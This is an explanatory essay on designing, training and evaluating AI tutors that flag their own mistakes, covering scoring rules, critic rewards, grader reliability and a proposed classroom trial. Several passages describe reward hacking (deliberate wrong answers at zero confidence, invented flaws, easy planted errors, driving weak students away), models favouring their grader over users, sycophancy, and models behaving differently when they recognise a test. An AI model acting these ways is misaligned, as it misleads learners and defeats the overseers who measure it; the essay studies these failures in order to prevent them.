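OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), starts from a different idea of autonomy. In the October version, its first general principle is to maximise users' freedom to use and customise the tool as they need. That is compatible with teaching, but also with just giving answers to a student who wants nothing else. The February version included "Express uncertainty" among its defaults, according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. It was a guideline, which OpenAI defined as an instruction that context can override implicitly. For example, a request to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against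 swearing. A student who asks for a short, confident answer might therefore switch off the tutor's warnings without meaning to. The rules against lying and sycophancy were harder to remove because users had to override them explicitly.

OpenAI's study mode aims to teach through guided questions and hints, but that aim doesn't cover what the tutor should do about its own mistakes. Google's LearnLM follows the teaching instructions it receives, so it is told to question its own answers only if someone writes that into the instructions.

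A model may also fail to follow its developer's written aims. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. OpenAI has built a set of tests to measure how well its models follow the *Model Spec*, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the spec as a goal that the company keeps working towards.

### Instructions in a prompt

The easiest method is to give the tutor written instructions. A teacher could write, "Flag any claim you are unsure of, give your reason and name a source to check." The instruction precedes every conversation, but the model may not follow it.

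*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations with 217 chatbots that college educators had set up by writing instructions in ordinary language. It checked 900 conversations between the chatbots and their intended users, mostly students, against what each educator had asked for. The chatbot skipped a required step in 53.8% of these conversations, broke a restriction in 16.6%, and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. Flagging doubtful claims would be another required step, and there is no reason to expect chatbots to follow it more reliably than the others.

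The researchers then built a control layer around each chatbot without changing the educator's prompt. Before the conversation, a model extracted what the educator expected the learner to do and stored each requirement with a supporting quotation. The chatbot opened by explaining its role. For every reply, it received the stored requirements and six prompts, each aimed at one common failure. One was an instruction to ground its claims in the available evidence and check its reasoning.

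Two hundred college students tried ten of the chatbots, half of them with the control layer and half without. With the control layer, the average number of target failures per conversation, out of a possible six, was 65.2% lower (0.489 versus 1.406).

| Conversations with this failure | Original chatbot | With control layer |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Too much information at once | 39.7% | 7.6% |
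| Several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Broke a restriction | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| No explanation of its role | 6.9% | 0.9% |

The control layer was most effective on the form of replies, such as their length and the number of questions in them. It was least effective on skipped steps, which still occurred in almost a third of conversations. The drop in incorrect content is the most promising result for a tutor that checks itself, but it was a drop from roughly ten conversations to two. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided what counted as incorrect, and it would miss any mistake it shared with the chatbot.

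The researchers wrote the six prompts to prevent six failures and then counted those failures, so a large improvement is not surprising. They paid participants to play the intended user for at least three minutes and did not measure whether the participants learned anything. Chatbots with the control layer gave answers away too early slightly more often (9.8% against 6.0%), though a difference this small could be due to chance.

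### Learning from example dialogues

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples until its replies resemble them. For a tutor that teaches scrutiny, the examples could show it stating a sum without a caveat, warning that a definition is doubtful, accepting a sound objection, and keeping its answer when an objection is baseless.

Such examples are hard to write because the warnings have to match the errors this particular model makes. If a teacher writes a warning about the definition of a p-value and the model already gets that definition right, it learns to doubt a correct answer. If she writes a confident answer about an obscure battle that the model has no information about, it learns to sound sure when it is guessing. A developer would have to test the model on each claim first and attach warnings to the ones it often gets wrong. A new version of the model would need new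 examples.

Real tutoring dialogues are also difficult to train on because they are full of students' mistakes. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) fine-tuned two open Vicuna models on 648 dialogues about college biology. One copy of each model learned to write the student's turns, including the misconceptions, and another learned to write the tutor's. The researchers then gave all the copies standard tests unrelated to the dialogues. The smaller model's scores were as follows.

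| Training | School science questions | Questions that invite common falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| Tutor's turns | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Student's turns | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Student's turns, with markers | 45.5% | 44.7% |

Learning to write like a student made the model less accurate, while learning to write like a tutor made hardly any difference. In the last row, the researchers put special markers around every student turn so that the model could tell when to imitate a student, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. On a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy barely changed whatever the training (51.0% before, 50.8% after learning the student's turns). The model seems to have learned to answer as a confused student would, and probably had not forgotten much.

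Sonkar and colleagues want one model to play both tutor and student. They argue that a separate student model would not be enough, because different students have misconceptions that contradict each other. For example, one student solves Ax = B as x = A/B and another as x = B − A, and a consistent model could not hold both rules. This argument assumes that models cannot easily represent contradictory rules, which is doubtful because a language model can easily write dialogue for two characters who disagree.

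A developer who only needs a tutor can take the simpler option of training on the tutor's turns alone. The model still reads the student's mistakes and learns to respond to them, but it never learns to produce them. The exception is a tutor that plants errors for practice, because its own turns contain false statements. Markers hidden from the learner might distinguish these from sincere claims, and would also provide the record of planted errors that a fair exercise needs. The experiment did not include such markers, and the Vicuna models are small and old.

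Askell and colleagues report that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often changes the model more broadly. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help may come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. A tutor trained to put a disclaimer under every reply could learn the same priority.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

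A developer can train a model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer therefore needs a scoring rule that gives the highest score when the model states its confidence honestly.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, does this. Suppose that a model gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let a be 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The penalty is

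(q − a)²

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the model pays (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. On average it pays

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's stated confidence, q, affects (q − p)² but not p(1 − p). Since (q − p)² reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p, the best policy is to state the true chance, p.

Suppose a model's stated confidence is scored by squared error, and its answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. Stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21. Overstating the confidence as 1 raises the penalty to 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, and understating it as 0.5 raises it to 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25.

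Squaring the distance between q and a is essential. If the penalty were the distance itself, a model with a 70% chance of being right would incur an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for saying 0.7, but only 0.30 for saying 1.0. A developer who chose this reasonable-looking penalty would train the model to exaggerate its confidence. Statisticians call a score "proper" if reporting one's true confidence gives the best expected score.

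### Adding confidence to a reward for correctness

Used alone, the Brier score has a serious loophole. A model can give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and pay nothing, which beats the 0.21 that it would pay for an honest attempt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, were open to this trick. Their own reward adds a point for being right:

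reward = a − (q − a)²

If the model honestly states its chance p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. An honest attempt at p = 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while a deliberate mistake earns 0.

Some proper scores can still favour a deliberate mistake over an honest answer. The logarithmic score imposes a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. At p = 0.5, an honest answer then scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake scores 0.

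Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs to read. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model would have reason to be more confident in some answers than others. They compared it with a copy rewarded only for correct answers.

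| | Trained only to be right | Trained with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence. A gap of 0.03 is very good. Separation again runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Training only for correctness left the model's confidence useless for deciding which answers to check. The new reward made it useful, with almost no loss of accuracy.

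Asking for the same thing in a prompt did much less. Telling the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty before stating it reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. This is good evidence that developers can't rely on instructions to get honest confidence from a model that was rewarded for guessing during training.

The training is weak on unfamiliar questions, where a calibration error of 0.21 is too large for a tutor that has to tell a 5% risk of error from a 20% one. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. A tutor would need this training in every subject it teaches, and subjects such as history have few questions that a program can mark.

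Training on examples did not easily solve this problem. Before a similar experiment in mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty by a stronger model. This copy became the best calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the copy without the fine-tuning.

The Brier score also gives a model only a weak incentive to separate its doubtful answers from its safe ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer gets an average penalty of 0.21. If it could identify which half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and which half have a 50% chance, stating those figures would lower the penalty to (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17, an improvement of only 0.04. The incentive shrinks as a tutor improves. For a tutor that is right 95% of the time, identifying the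 tenth of its claims that have only a 68% chance of being right, and stating 98% confidence in the rest, lowers the penalty by less than 0.01. Training should therefore use plenty of questions that the model often gets wrong.

Learners also need more than one confidence figure for a whole answer, since an explanation may contain eight claims, only one of which is shaky. *RL-ARC* (2026) partly addresses this by training models on the confidence they state in their reasoning as well as in their final answer. A tutor must then put its doubts into words. Damani and colleagues describe work by Stengel-Eskin and others that rewards a model according to how confident a listener takes it to be. That seems closer to what a tutor needs, because the meaning of "I'm fairly sure" depends on how learners interpret it.

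### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy under such marking. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who want a high place in the rankings therefore have an incentive to train models to guess rather than abstain.

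They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.6 points by answering at the lowest of these thresholds and 0.2 at the middle one, but it loses a full point on average at the highest, where it should abstain.

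A stated confidence threshold suits tutoring because some mistakes matter more than others. A nursing tutor could use a threshold of 0.99 for drug doses, where it would lose 99 points for a wrong answer, and 0.5 when a student asks for a rough guess about an exam topic.

Kalai and colleagues propose this for tests but did not train a model with it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, used rewards structured this way to train models on logic puzzles. They also found that leading models almost never abstained when a prompt merely warned them of severe penalties, which is another reason not to rely on prompts.

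Saying "I don't know" is honest but doesn't help a learner make progress. A tutor should usually give its best answer, warn that it may be wrong, and suggest a way to check it. The training score would therefore need a value for this kind of answer, somewhere between the values for a confident answer and for "I don't know". This extension is only an idea so far.

### Rewards for finding real flaws

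A tutor also has to find specific mistakes in its own explanations and in text that students bring from elsewhere. A developer could reward it for each real flaw it identifies.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, partly on programs into which people had inserted mistakes. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. A tutor that reported nonexistent errors would teach students to distrust correct work.

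The obvious way for a model to game this reward is to invent flaws. If a real flaw earns a point and a false alarm carries no penalty, the model scores best by objecting to everything. Training must therefore include flawless work and penalize false alarms. The right penalty follows from the same reasoning as the threshold for "I don't know". In the earlier example of a student about to spend half an hour on a definition, a warning was worthwhile if the chance of error was above one in twelve. For a model to follow that rule, the penalty for a false alarm should be 1/11 of the reward for a real flaw. This ratio matches the effect on the student's time, since a justified warning saves her 22 minutes net on average and an unjustified one wastes two.

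The model should get the same reward for pointing out a flaw in its own reply as for pointing out the same flaw in someone else's. Training should not add a bonus for treating both equally, because a model could easily earn it by overlooking more of other people's mistakes. Training should also use errors that the model has made itself. Models correct planted mistakes far more easily than their own, so a reward based on planted mistakes would mostly reinforce a skill they already have.

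Rewarding a tutor for finding flaws in its own explanations, while a learner is relying on them, is still a proposal.

### Rewards for what learners can do later

All these rewards score the tutor's text, so a tutor could earn all of them and still leave its students unable to work without it. In experiments with fractions, Liu and colleagues found that people performed worse after the AI was taken away. They want developers to optimise what people can do without AI as well as with it, though they trained no model themselves. They expect surface measures such as Socratic questioning to be "band-aids", because people will always be tempted to hand over the work to a tool that can answer everything.

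In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to choose what kind of AI help people should see on each decision. The policies trained to improve decisions worked well, while those trained to improve people's learning helped only some of the time.

Learning is hard to use as a reward because it appears late and varies a great deal between students. A reward at the end of the session would have missed the benefit of the error exercises in the decimal studies, which took a week to show. Because students vary so much, a developer would need about 270 students on each of two versions of a tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 standard deviations in later test scores, the size of the gain from the tutor in the fencing experiment. A trial of that size is practical for choosing between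 two finished tutors, but not for scoring each of the many thousands of replies that reinforcement learning needs.

Using simulated students would be faster than using real ones, but Liu, Xiao and colleagues cite research showing that the two differ substantially. A more realistic plan is to train the tutor on rewards that can be measured quickly, such as calibration, and then test versions with real learners to decide which to keep.

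A tutor could also game this reward. It could drill the questions it expects on the test, so the test has to use problems the tutor has never seen. It could raise its students' average score by discouraging weak students until they leave, so the developer has to count everyone who started. The test must ask students to judge right and wrong answers from an AI system as well as solve problems in the subject. Otherwise a tutor could raise marks in statistics while its students kept accepting a chatbot's answers without checking them.

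### Easy errors and pleased graders

If a tutor is rewarded whenever learners catch the errors it plants, it will do best by planting obvious ones. The learners' success rate will then rise while their judgement stays the same. Rewarding errors that learners miss would be worse, because it would train the tutor to deceive them. The developer can avoid both problems by having someone else choose the errors, ideally from a file of real AI mistakes, and by basing the reward on how well learners judge answers that the tutor did not write.

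The hardest problem is grading. For much of what a tutor should do, such as replying well to an objection, a program cannot check the result, so a person or another language model has to grade it. A model in training learns to produce what its grader rewards. If graders reward humble phrases, the tutor may learn to sound humble while warning learners about the wrong claims. Language models are also weak graders of this kind of behaviour. GPT-5.2, for example, was a weak grader of its own sycophantic replies.

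*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) offers direct evidence of this drift. The researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run more often did what they had been taught the grader rewarded. The run had no safety training and the researchers instilled the beliefs artificially, so the result doesn't show how a finished tutor would behave. But it suggests that more reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader, and a tutor with that habit might take less care with its warnings when a conversation looks like homework than when it looks like a test.

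A developer can reduce the danger by grading facts wherever possible, such as whether a claim the tutor flagged was wrong, regardless of how modestly the tutor flagged it. For claims with known answers, a program can check this without evaluating the tutor's tone.

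## How the behaviour could be checked

A developer who has trained a tutor to question its own claims needs separate tests of whether it does so and whether learners get better at judging AI answers as a result. A tutor could put every warning in the right place, and students could still learn nothing from it because they never open the chat. Learners can also do well in spite of a tutor. The mathematics learners improved even though their feedback always contained an error.

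Tests of the tutor need no learners and cost little, so it makes sense to run them first.

### Warnings and errors

A developer can check whether the tutor's warnings fall on the claims that are wrong by collecting its ordinary replies on the topics it will teach and splitting them into single claims. Experts mark each claim right or wrong with the warnings removed, so that the warnings can't influence their verdicts. The developer then restores the warnings and counts how many of the wrong claims and how many of the right ones carry a warning.

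| | Wrong claims | Right claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a warning** | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **Without a warning** | 8 | 162 | 170 |

Precision is the share of warnings that fall on wrong claims, here 12/30 = 40%. Recall is the share of wrong claims that carry a warning, here 12/20 = 60%. Warnings placed at random would have a precision of about 10%, the overall error rate, so these warnings are informative. Both figures are needed, because a tutor that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%, and one that gave a single justified warning would have a precision of 100%.

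Precision also depends on how many errors the test contains. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, the models' hedges had a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 24.7%. The precision looks respectable until one notices that about 44% of all the answers were wrong. The models also hedged 11.1% of their right answers. If a tutor with the same habits were wrong only 5% of the time, its precision would be

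(0.05 × 0.247) / (0.05 × 0.247 + 0.95 × 0.111) ≈ 10%.

Nine in ten warnings would then be false alarms. A developer should therefore test the tutor on ordinary questions rather than a collection of hard ones.

The developer can also ask the tutor how confident it is in each claim, without showing learners the figure. Plotting the share of correct claims against stated confidence gives a calibration curve, which is a straight diagonal line for a perfectly calibrated tutor. Results for the same 200 claims might look like this, with the tutor's warnings attached to the 30 claims in the last row.

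| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 120 | 118 | 98% |
| 90% | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |

The average gap between confidence and accuracy is only about 2 percentage points, but the tutor is overconfident by 10 points about the claims it doubts most, where a learner needs an accurate figure. With 30 claims, a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 170 claims in that row alone.

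Experts should also read the warnings, because a warning about a wrong claim counts as a success in the first table even if it sends the student to the wrong chapter.

Learners may not respond to a tutor's real warnings as they would to perfect ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that when researchers added hedges to all 36 of an AI's wrong turns in a conversation, and to no others, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. When they placed the hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, the hedges fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones, and none of the changes in acceptance was statistically significant. With so few turns, a real effect could have gone undetected.

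### The same text under different labels

A second test checks whether the tutor criticizes its own work as readily as anyone else's. The developer takes passages with known errors, preferably errors that models have actually made, and mixes in some passages without errors. In separate sessions, the developer labels each passage as the tutor's own earlier explanation, as another model's, as a classmate's, and with no author named, and asks the tutor to list the mistakes each time. Because the text is identical, any differences in the mistakes listed that persist over several runs come from the label.

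The label on a piece of work can affect how a model scores it. In the experiment behind *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models scored sets of story elements on a seven-point scale. The researchers introduced the same set as "your own selection" in some runs and as another language model's in others. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the "your own selection" label, and all ten models showed a difference in that direction. Who had actually chosen the set made no difference.

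Those were judgements of taste, and a tutor looking for a wrong formula may be harder to sway. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores slightly but lowered scores for feasibility. The researchers did not test a human label, but they cite work by Marioriyad and colleagues in which models favoured text labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's. A tutor might therefore be too lenient with a classmate's notes as well as with its own output.

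The developer should also place some errors inside the tutor's previous reply, as Tsui did, because telling a model that a passage is its own is not quite the same as having it continue from its own mistake.

A tutor that misses every error treats all authors equally, so equal treatment is not enough for a pass. The result should include the share of errors the tutor found under each author label and the number of errors it reported in passages that had none.

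### Sound and unsound objections

The third test checks whether the tutor changes its answer for good reasons. It needs all four combinations of a right or wrong answer with a sound or unsound objection. The developer should score the final answer and the stated reason separately.

The test also needs a neutral request, such as "Please go through that again." The truss test by Apostolakis and colleagues did not include one. If a tutor abandons 4% of its correct answers after a neutral request and 15% after a baseless objection, the objection accounts for about 11 percentage points.

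*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a way to tell stubbornness from sycophancy, using cases where the model's first answer, the user's claim and the answer supported by the supplied evidence are all different. For example, a tutor reads 12 from a table in an exercise. The student insists on 15 but also pastes in her teacher's corrected table, which gives 14. A tutor that stays at 12 is stubborn, one that moves to 15 has given in, and one that moves to 14 has used the evidence. In that benchmark the evidence is deliberately false, and models score well by following it. A tutor should sometimes doubt a handout, so its test should include some unreliable corrections as well as real ones.

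The test's set-up can change the result. Lee recommends letting models reply at full length and reporting both how often they correct mistakes and how often they give in when challenged. Gupta and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks use a fixed script for the challenge, and cite research in which phrasing a user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured sycophancy. A developer should test several wordings and report how much the results vary.

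Leaving out the sound objections would be the worst mistake. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to be sycophantic, the models adopted fewer of the user's claims but also fewer claims from reliable sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for frontier models). Measuring only the first drop would have made the instructions look like a pure improvement.

### Long conversations and SafeTutors

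A tutor may be candid in its first reply and less so after an hour with a friendly or impatient student. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a "frame flip", in which a tutor corrects a misconception and then abandons the correction in its next turn to agree with the student.

To test whether the tutor's warnings fade in long conversations, the developer can ask the same questions, chosen because their answers are likely to be doubtful, at the first, fifteenth and fortieth turn of different conversations and compare the precision and recall of the warnings. Using the same questions matters because later topics in a course are often harder. The student should be neutral in some conversations, and praise the tutor or complain about its warnings in others. If the warnings disappear only when the student praises or complains, the cause is the student's behaviour rather than the conversation's length.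 The developer should also check whether the tutor repeats a warning when it reuses the doubtful claim ten turns later.

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of this general kind. It contains 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry, all written to elicit bad teaching. It sorts possible harms into 11 categories with 48 subtypes. The "pedagogical relationship" category includes over-trust in AI authority, which means presenting the tutor as unquestionably right or discouraging learners from checking. The "reflective–critical" category includes presenting conclusions as beyond doubt.

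The researchers tested ten open-weight models and GPT-5 mini. Three other models graded the replies by majority vote. These are the failure rates in physics for four of the models.

| | Pedagogical relationship, single reply | Pedagogical relationship, conversation | Reflective–critical, single reply | Reflective–critical, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8.7% | 92.9% | 59.4% | 85.4% |
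| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.6% | 50.0% | 80.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.6% | 58.7% | 70.7% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6% | 95.7% | 85.5% | 95.9% |

Across all models and subjects, failures in the pedagogical relationship category rose from 17.7% of single replies to 77.8% of conversations. This rise does not establish Hazra and colleagues' conclusion that longer dialogue makes tutors worse, because a conversation ran for five to eight turns and failed if the tutor lapsed in any of them. A tutor with a constant, independent 17.7% chance of a lapse in each turn would fail 1 − 0.823⁵ = 62% of five-turn conversations and 79% of eight-turn ones. Lapses within a conversation are not independent, and the simulated students pressed harder as they went on, so some decline is plausible. Reporting the failure rate for each turn would show whether it occurred.

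The scores also don't measure over-trust well. Each score covers a whole category, and the category that includes over-trust, pedagogical relationship, also includes emotional attachment and loss of independence. The instructions for grading conversations let graders fail a tutor in any category for giving no hints or asking no open questions. Most of the models are old and small by current standards.

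*SafeTutors* is useful for finding tutors that never invite scrutiny, but it cannot show whether a tutor invites scrutiny in the right places, as calibrated self-criticism requires. A tutor that flatly stated that 7 × 8 = 56 could fail for presenting a conclusion as settled, while one that invited students to question everything might pass.

### How far to trust the graders

Models can grade answers reliably when they only have to compare them with a known solution. Tsui found that three models all agreed on 95% of 238 such cases. Grading a tutor's conduct is much harder. In a replication reported in *FIGS* (2026), one grader flagged 93 cases of sycophancy and another flagged 40 in the same set of answers. Nine of the 40 cases flagged by the second grader were actually valid corrections.

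AI graders may do better when they read less at once. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rate whether students were exploring ideas or just seeking answers. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 when it judged each exchange separately and at 0.47 when it judged whole conversations. Agreement was worse on whether conversations were about homework. In one course, automatic methods flagged 72% of conversations as assignment-related, while human raters flagged 7%.

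Simple text measures are no substitute for expert ratings. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues had two experts rate 249 replies from a programming tutor. Measures such as length and similarity to the question had a correlation of at most about 0.3 with the ratings, and almost none with whether the guidance was accurate.

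Human graders need checking too, even when they agree, because they may be applying the same wrong rule. The two raters who scored answers for Sadi and colleagues agreed 92.5% of the time on whether an answer was correct. But both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, against their own rules, and the researchers had to change 247 labels.

A practical compromise is to let a model grade everything and have experts regrade a random sample. Suppose the model catches a share s of the real failures and wrongly fails a share f of the good replies. If it fails a share o of all replies, the true failure rate p is

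p = (o − f) / (s − f).

If a grader fails 14% of replies, catches 60% of real failures and wrongly fails 2% of good replies, the true failure rate p is 0.12 / 0.58, or about 21%. The sample has to include replies the grader passed, because estimating s, the share of real failures it catches, requires knowing how many it missed. The experts should also regrade a sample for each tutor in a comparison, because a grader may wrongly pass more replies from its own model than from others. GPT-5.2, for example, passed all of its own sycophantic replies.

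### Models that recognize a test

A tutor might behave better when a conversation looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for chance. A model that can recognize a test won't necessarily act differently in one, but copies of o3 from later in training sided more with their grader, which is a reason to check.

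Many test questions are easy to recognize as tests because they have no conversation history, contain exactly one neat error and ask for the answer in a fixed format. A developer can make them less obvious by using real tutoring conversations, with the students' permission, and changing a single sentence in each. Typing errors and half-finished thoughts should stay in.

The better safeguard is to compare test results with ordinary use. Experts can mark a random sample of claims from live sessions and calculate precision and recall as before. If the tutor flags 60% of its wrong claims in the test but only 35% in live sessions on similar topics, the test overstates how well it performs in ordinary use. The tutor may have recognised the test, or the live questions may have been harder. Rerunning the live questions in the test format would help show which. In either case, the live figure is the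 one that matters to a school.

### A randomized trial with learners

If a tutor passes, researchers could test whether it teaches scrutiny by randomly assigning students in an introductory statistics course to one of three versions of the tutor for a term. One version warns about specific claims, one prints a blanket disclaimer under every reply, and one gives no warnings. All three should run on the same model, give the same explanations and give away answers equally readily. Otherwise the trial would have the same problem as the Turkish experiment, where the two chatbots differed in several ways at once.

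Tests should make the tutor part of scheduled sessions. Kobler and colleagues studied four optional tutoring tools and found that between 41% and 60% of a semester's use fell in a single week, so a test of an optional tutor would mostly measure how students cram.

Before the term, every student takes a statistics test and judges a set of AI answers, some right and some wrong. During the term, all three versions make the same planted errors. The claim-specific version should flag planted errors and correct claims at about the same rates as the real tutor does, because nobody can build a tutor that flags every error and nothing else.

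At least one planted error should carry no claim-specific warning in any group, and the main measure of error detection should be whether students catch it. This shows whether they have learned to check for themselves or have come to assume that a claim without a warning is correct.

At the end of term, and again some weeks later, the students take three tests:

- They judge prepared answers from a different AI system, without warnings. The researchers calculate d′ and response bias from the right and wrong answers accepted.
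- They solve new statistics problems with that system available.
- They solve similar problems with no AI at all.

Using a different system matters because students could otherwise do well by remembering where their own tutor tends to make mistakes. The third test would detect a tutor that improved students' judgement of AI answers but did their statistics for them.

The results are more informative together than separately. If the claim-specific group catches more flagged errors but does no better with the other system, the warnings alert learners to particular errors but teach them little. If the group rejects more wrong answers but its rejections of right answers rise by the same number, the tutor has taught distrust. If the blanket-disclaimer group does equally well on every measure, the specific warnings were unnecessary.

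The analysis should include everyone whom the researchers assigned to a group, even students who stopped using the tutor.

### Why the trial needs about 250 learners per group

About 15% of users reported the statistics chatbot's planted errors. Suppose the researchers hope to raise detection to 25%, and each student meets one such error. They want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not (5% significance). The number of students needed in each group is

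n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01 ≈ 247,

or about 250 students per group and 750 in all.

Many trials would need more students. If a fifth drop out, researchers have to recruit about 310 per group. If they compare all three groups with each other and tighten the significance level to account for this, they need about 330. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 15% to 20%, takes about 900 per group.

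Assigning whole classes to the same tutor keeps friends in a class from comparing different tutors, but classmates resemble each other, so each learner adds less information. With classes of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the number of learners needed rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, to roughly 540 per group.

Showing each student more errors would reduce the number of students needed. With four errors each, and a correlation of 0.2 between one student's results on different errors, about 100 students per group would be enough. But each student would see four times as many falsehoods.

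The trial also has to be large enough to detect whether the teaching does harm by making students reject more right answers. If students normally accept 90% of right answers and each student judges only one, ruling out a fall to 85% would take about 565 students per group. Right answers don't mislead students, so each student can judge ten or twenty of them, which reduces the number needed to well below 250 per group.

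### Satisfaction and self-rated scepticism

It would be much easier to ask students whether they liked the tutor and whether they now question AI more, but a school that chose a tutor by its ratings would learn little about how students use it. Kobler and colleagues looked at ten recent papers that tested language-model tutors on real students, and nine relied on satisfaction surveys and self-reported learning. In a separate set of 100 conversations with ChatGPT about English writing, they found no significant correlation between students' satisfaction and any of their measures of how students used the chatbot (all were below 0.12 in absolute value). The sample is too small to rule out a weak link, and the measures describe students' behaviour, not what they learned.

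Students can even be more satisfied with worse teaching. Pupils who corrected errors in decimals learned more but liked the exercise less, and most students with a sycophantic chatbot did not notice that it was sycophantic. A tutor that warns students about its own claims gives them extra work, so doing this well might lower its ratings.

Self-rated scepticism has a different fault, which is that it doesn't distinguish students who are good at spotting errors from those who reject everything. Both may strongly agree that they question what AI tells them, and so get the same score. Students who have read warnings all term also know which answer sounds right. Self-rated confidence is no better. In a survey of a Boston University engineering course that Apostolakis and colleagues cite, 84.2% of students agreed at the end of the semester that they could tell whether an AI's solution was correct.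 Many of them may be able to, but agreeing with the statement doesn't demonstrate it.

Surveys are still worth including for what only students can report, such as whether the warnings were annoying or hard to understand.

### Protecting learners from the planted errors

Planting errors without telling students is hard to justify, so the consent form should say that a few of the tutor's statements will be deliberately wrong and will be corrected in the same session. This warning will make students more watchful. If it raises detection in the ordinary group from 15% to 30%, the study will need about 350 students per group instead of 250 to find a ten-point improvement. A small pilot would give a better estimate of the ordinary group's detection rate.

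The errors should concern points that no later lesson depends on and that do not appear in graded work. As soon as the software has recorded whether the student accepted an error, it should correct it and ask her to use the true statement in a short exercise. Students who close the window before seeing the correction should see it before anything else at their next login and also receive it by email.

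If the final test included a question about each false statement, the results would show whether the corrections worked, and a teacher could then help any student who still believed one. Someone outside the research team should watch these results during the term and have the power to stop the trial if many students keep the false beliefs.

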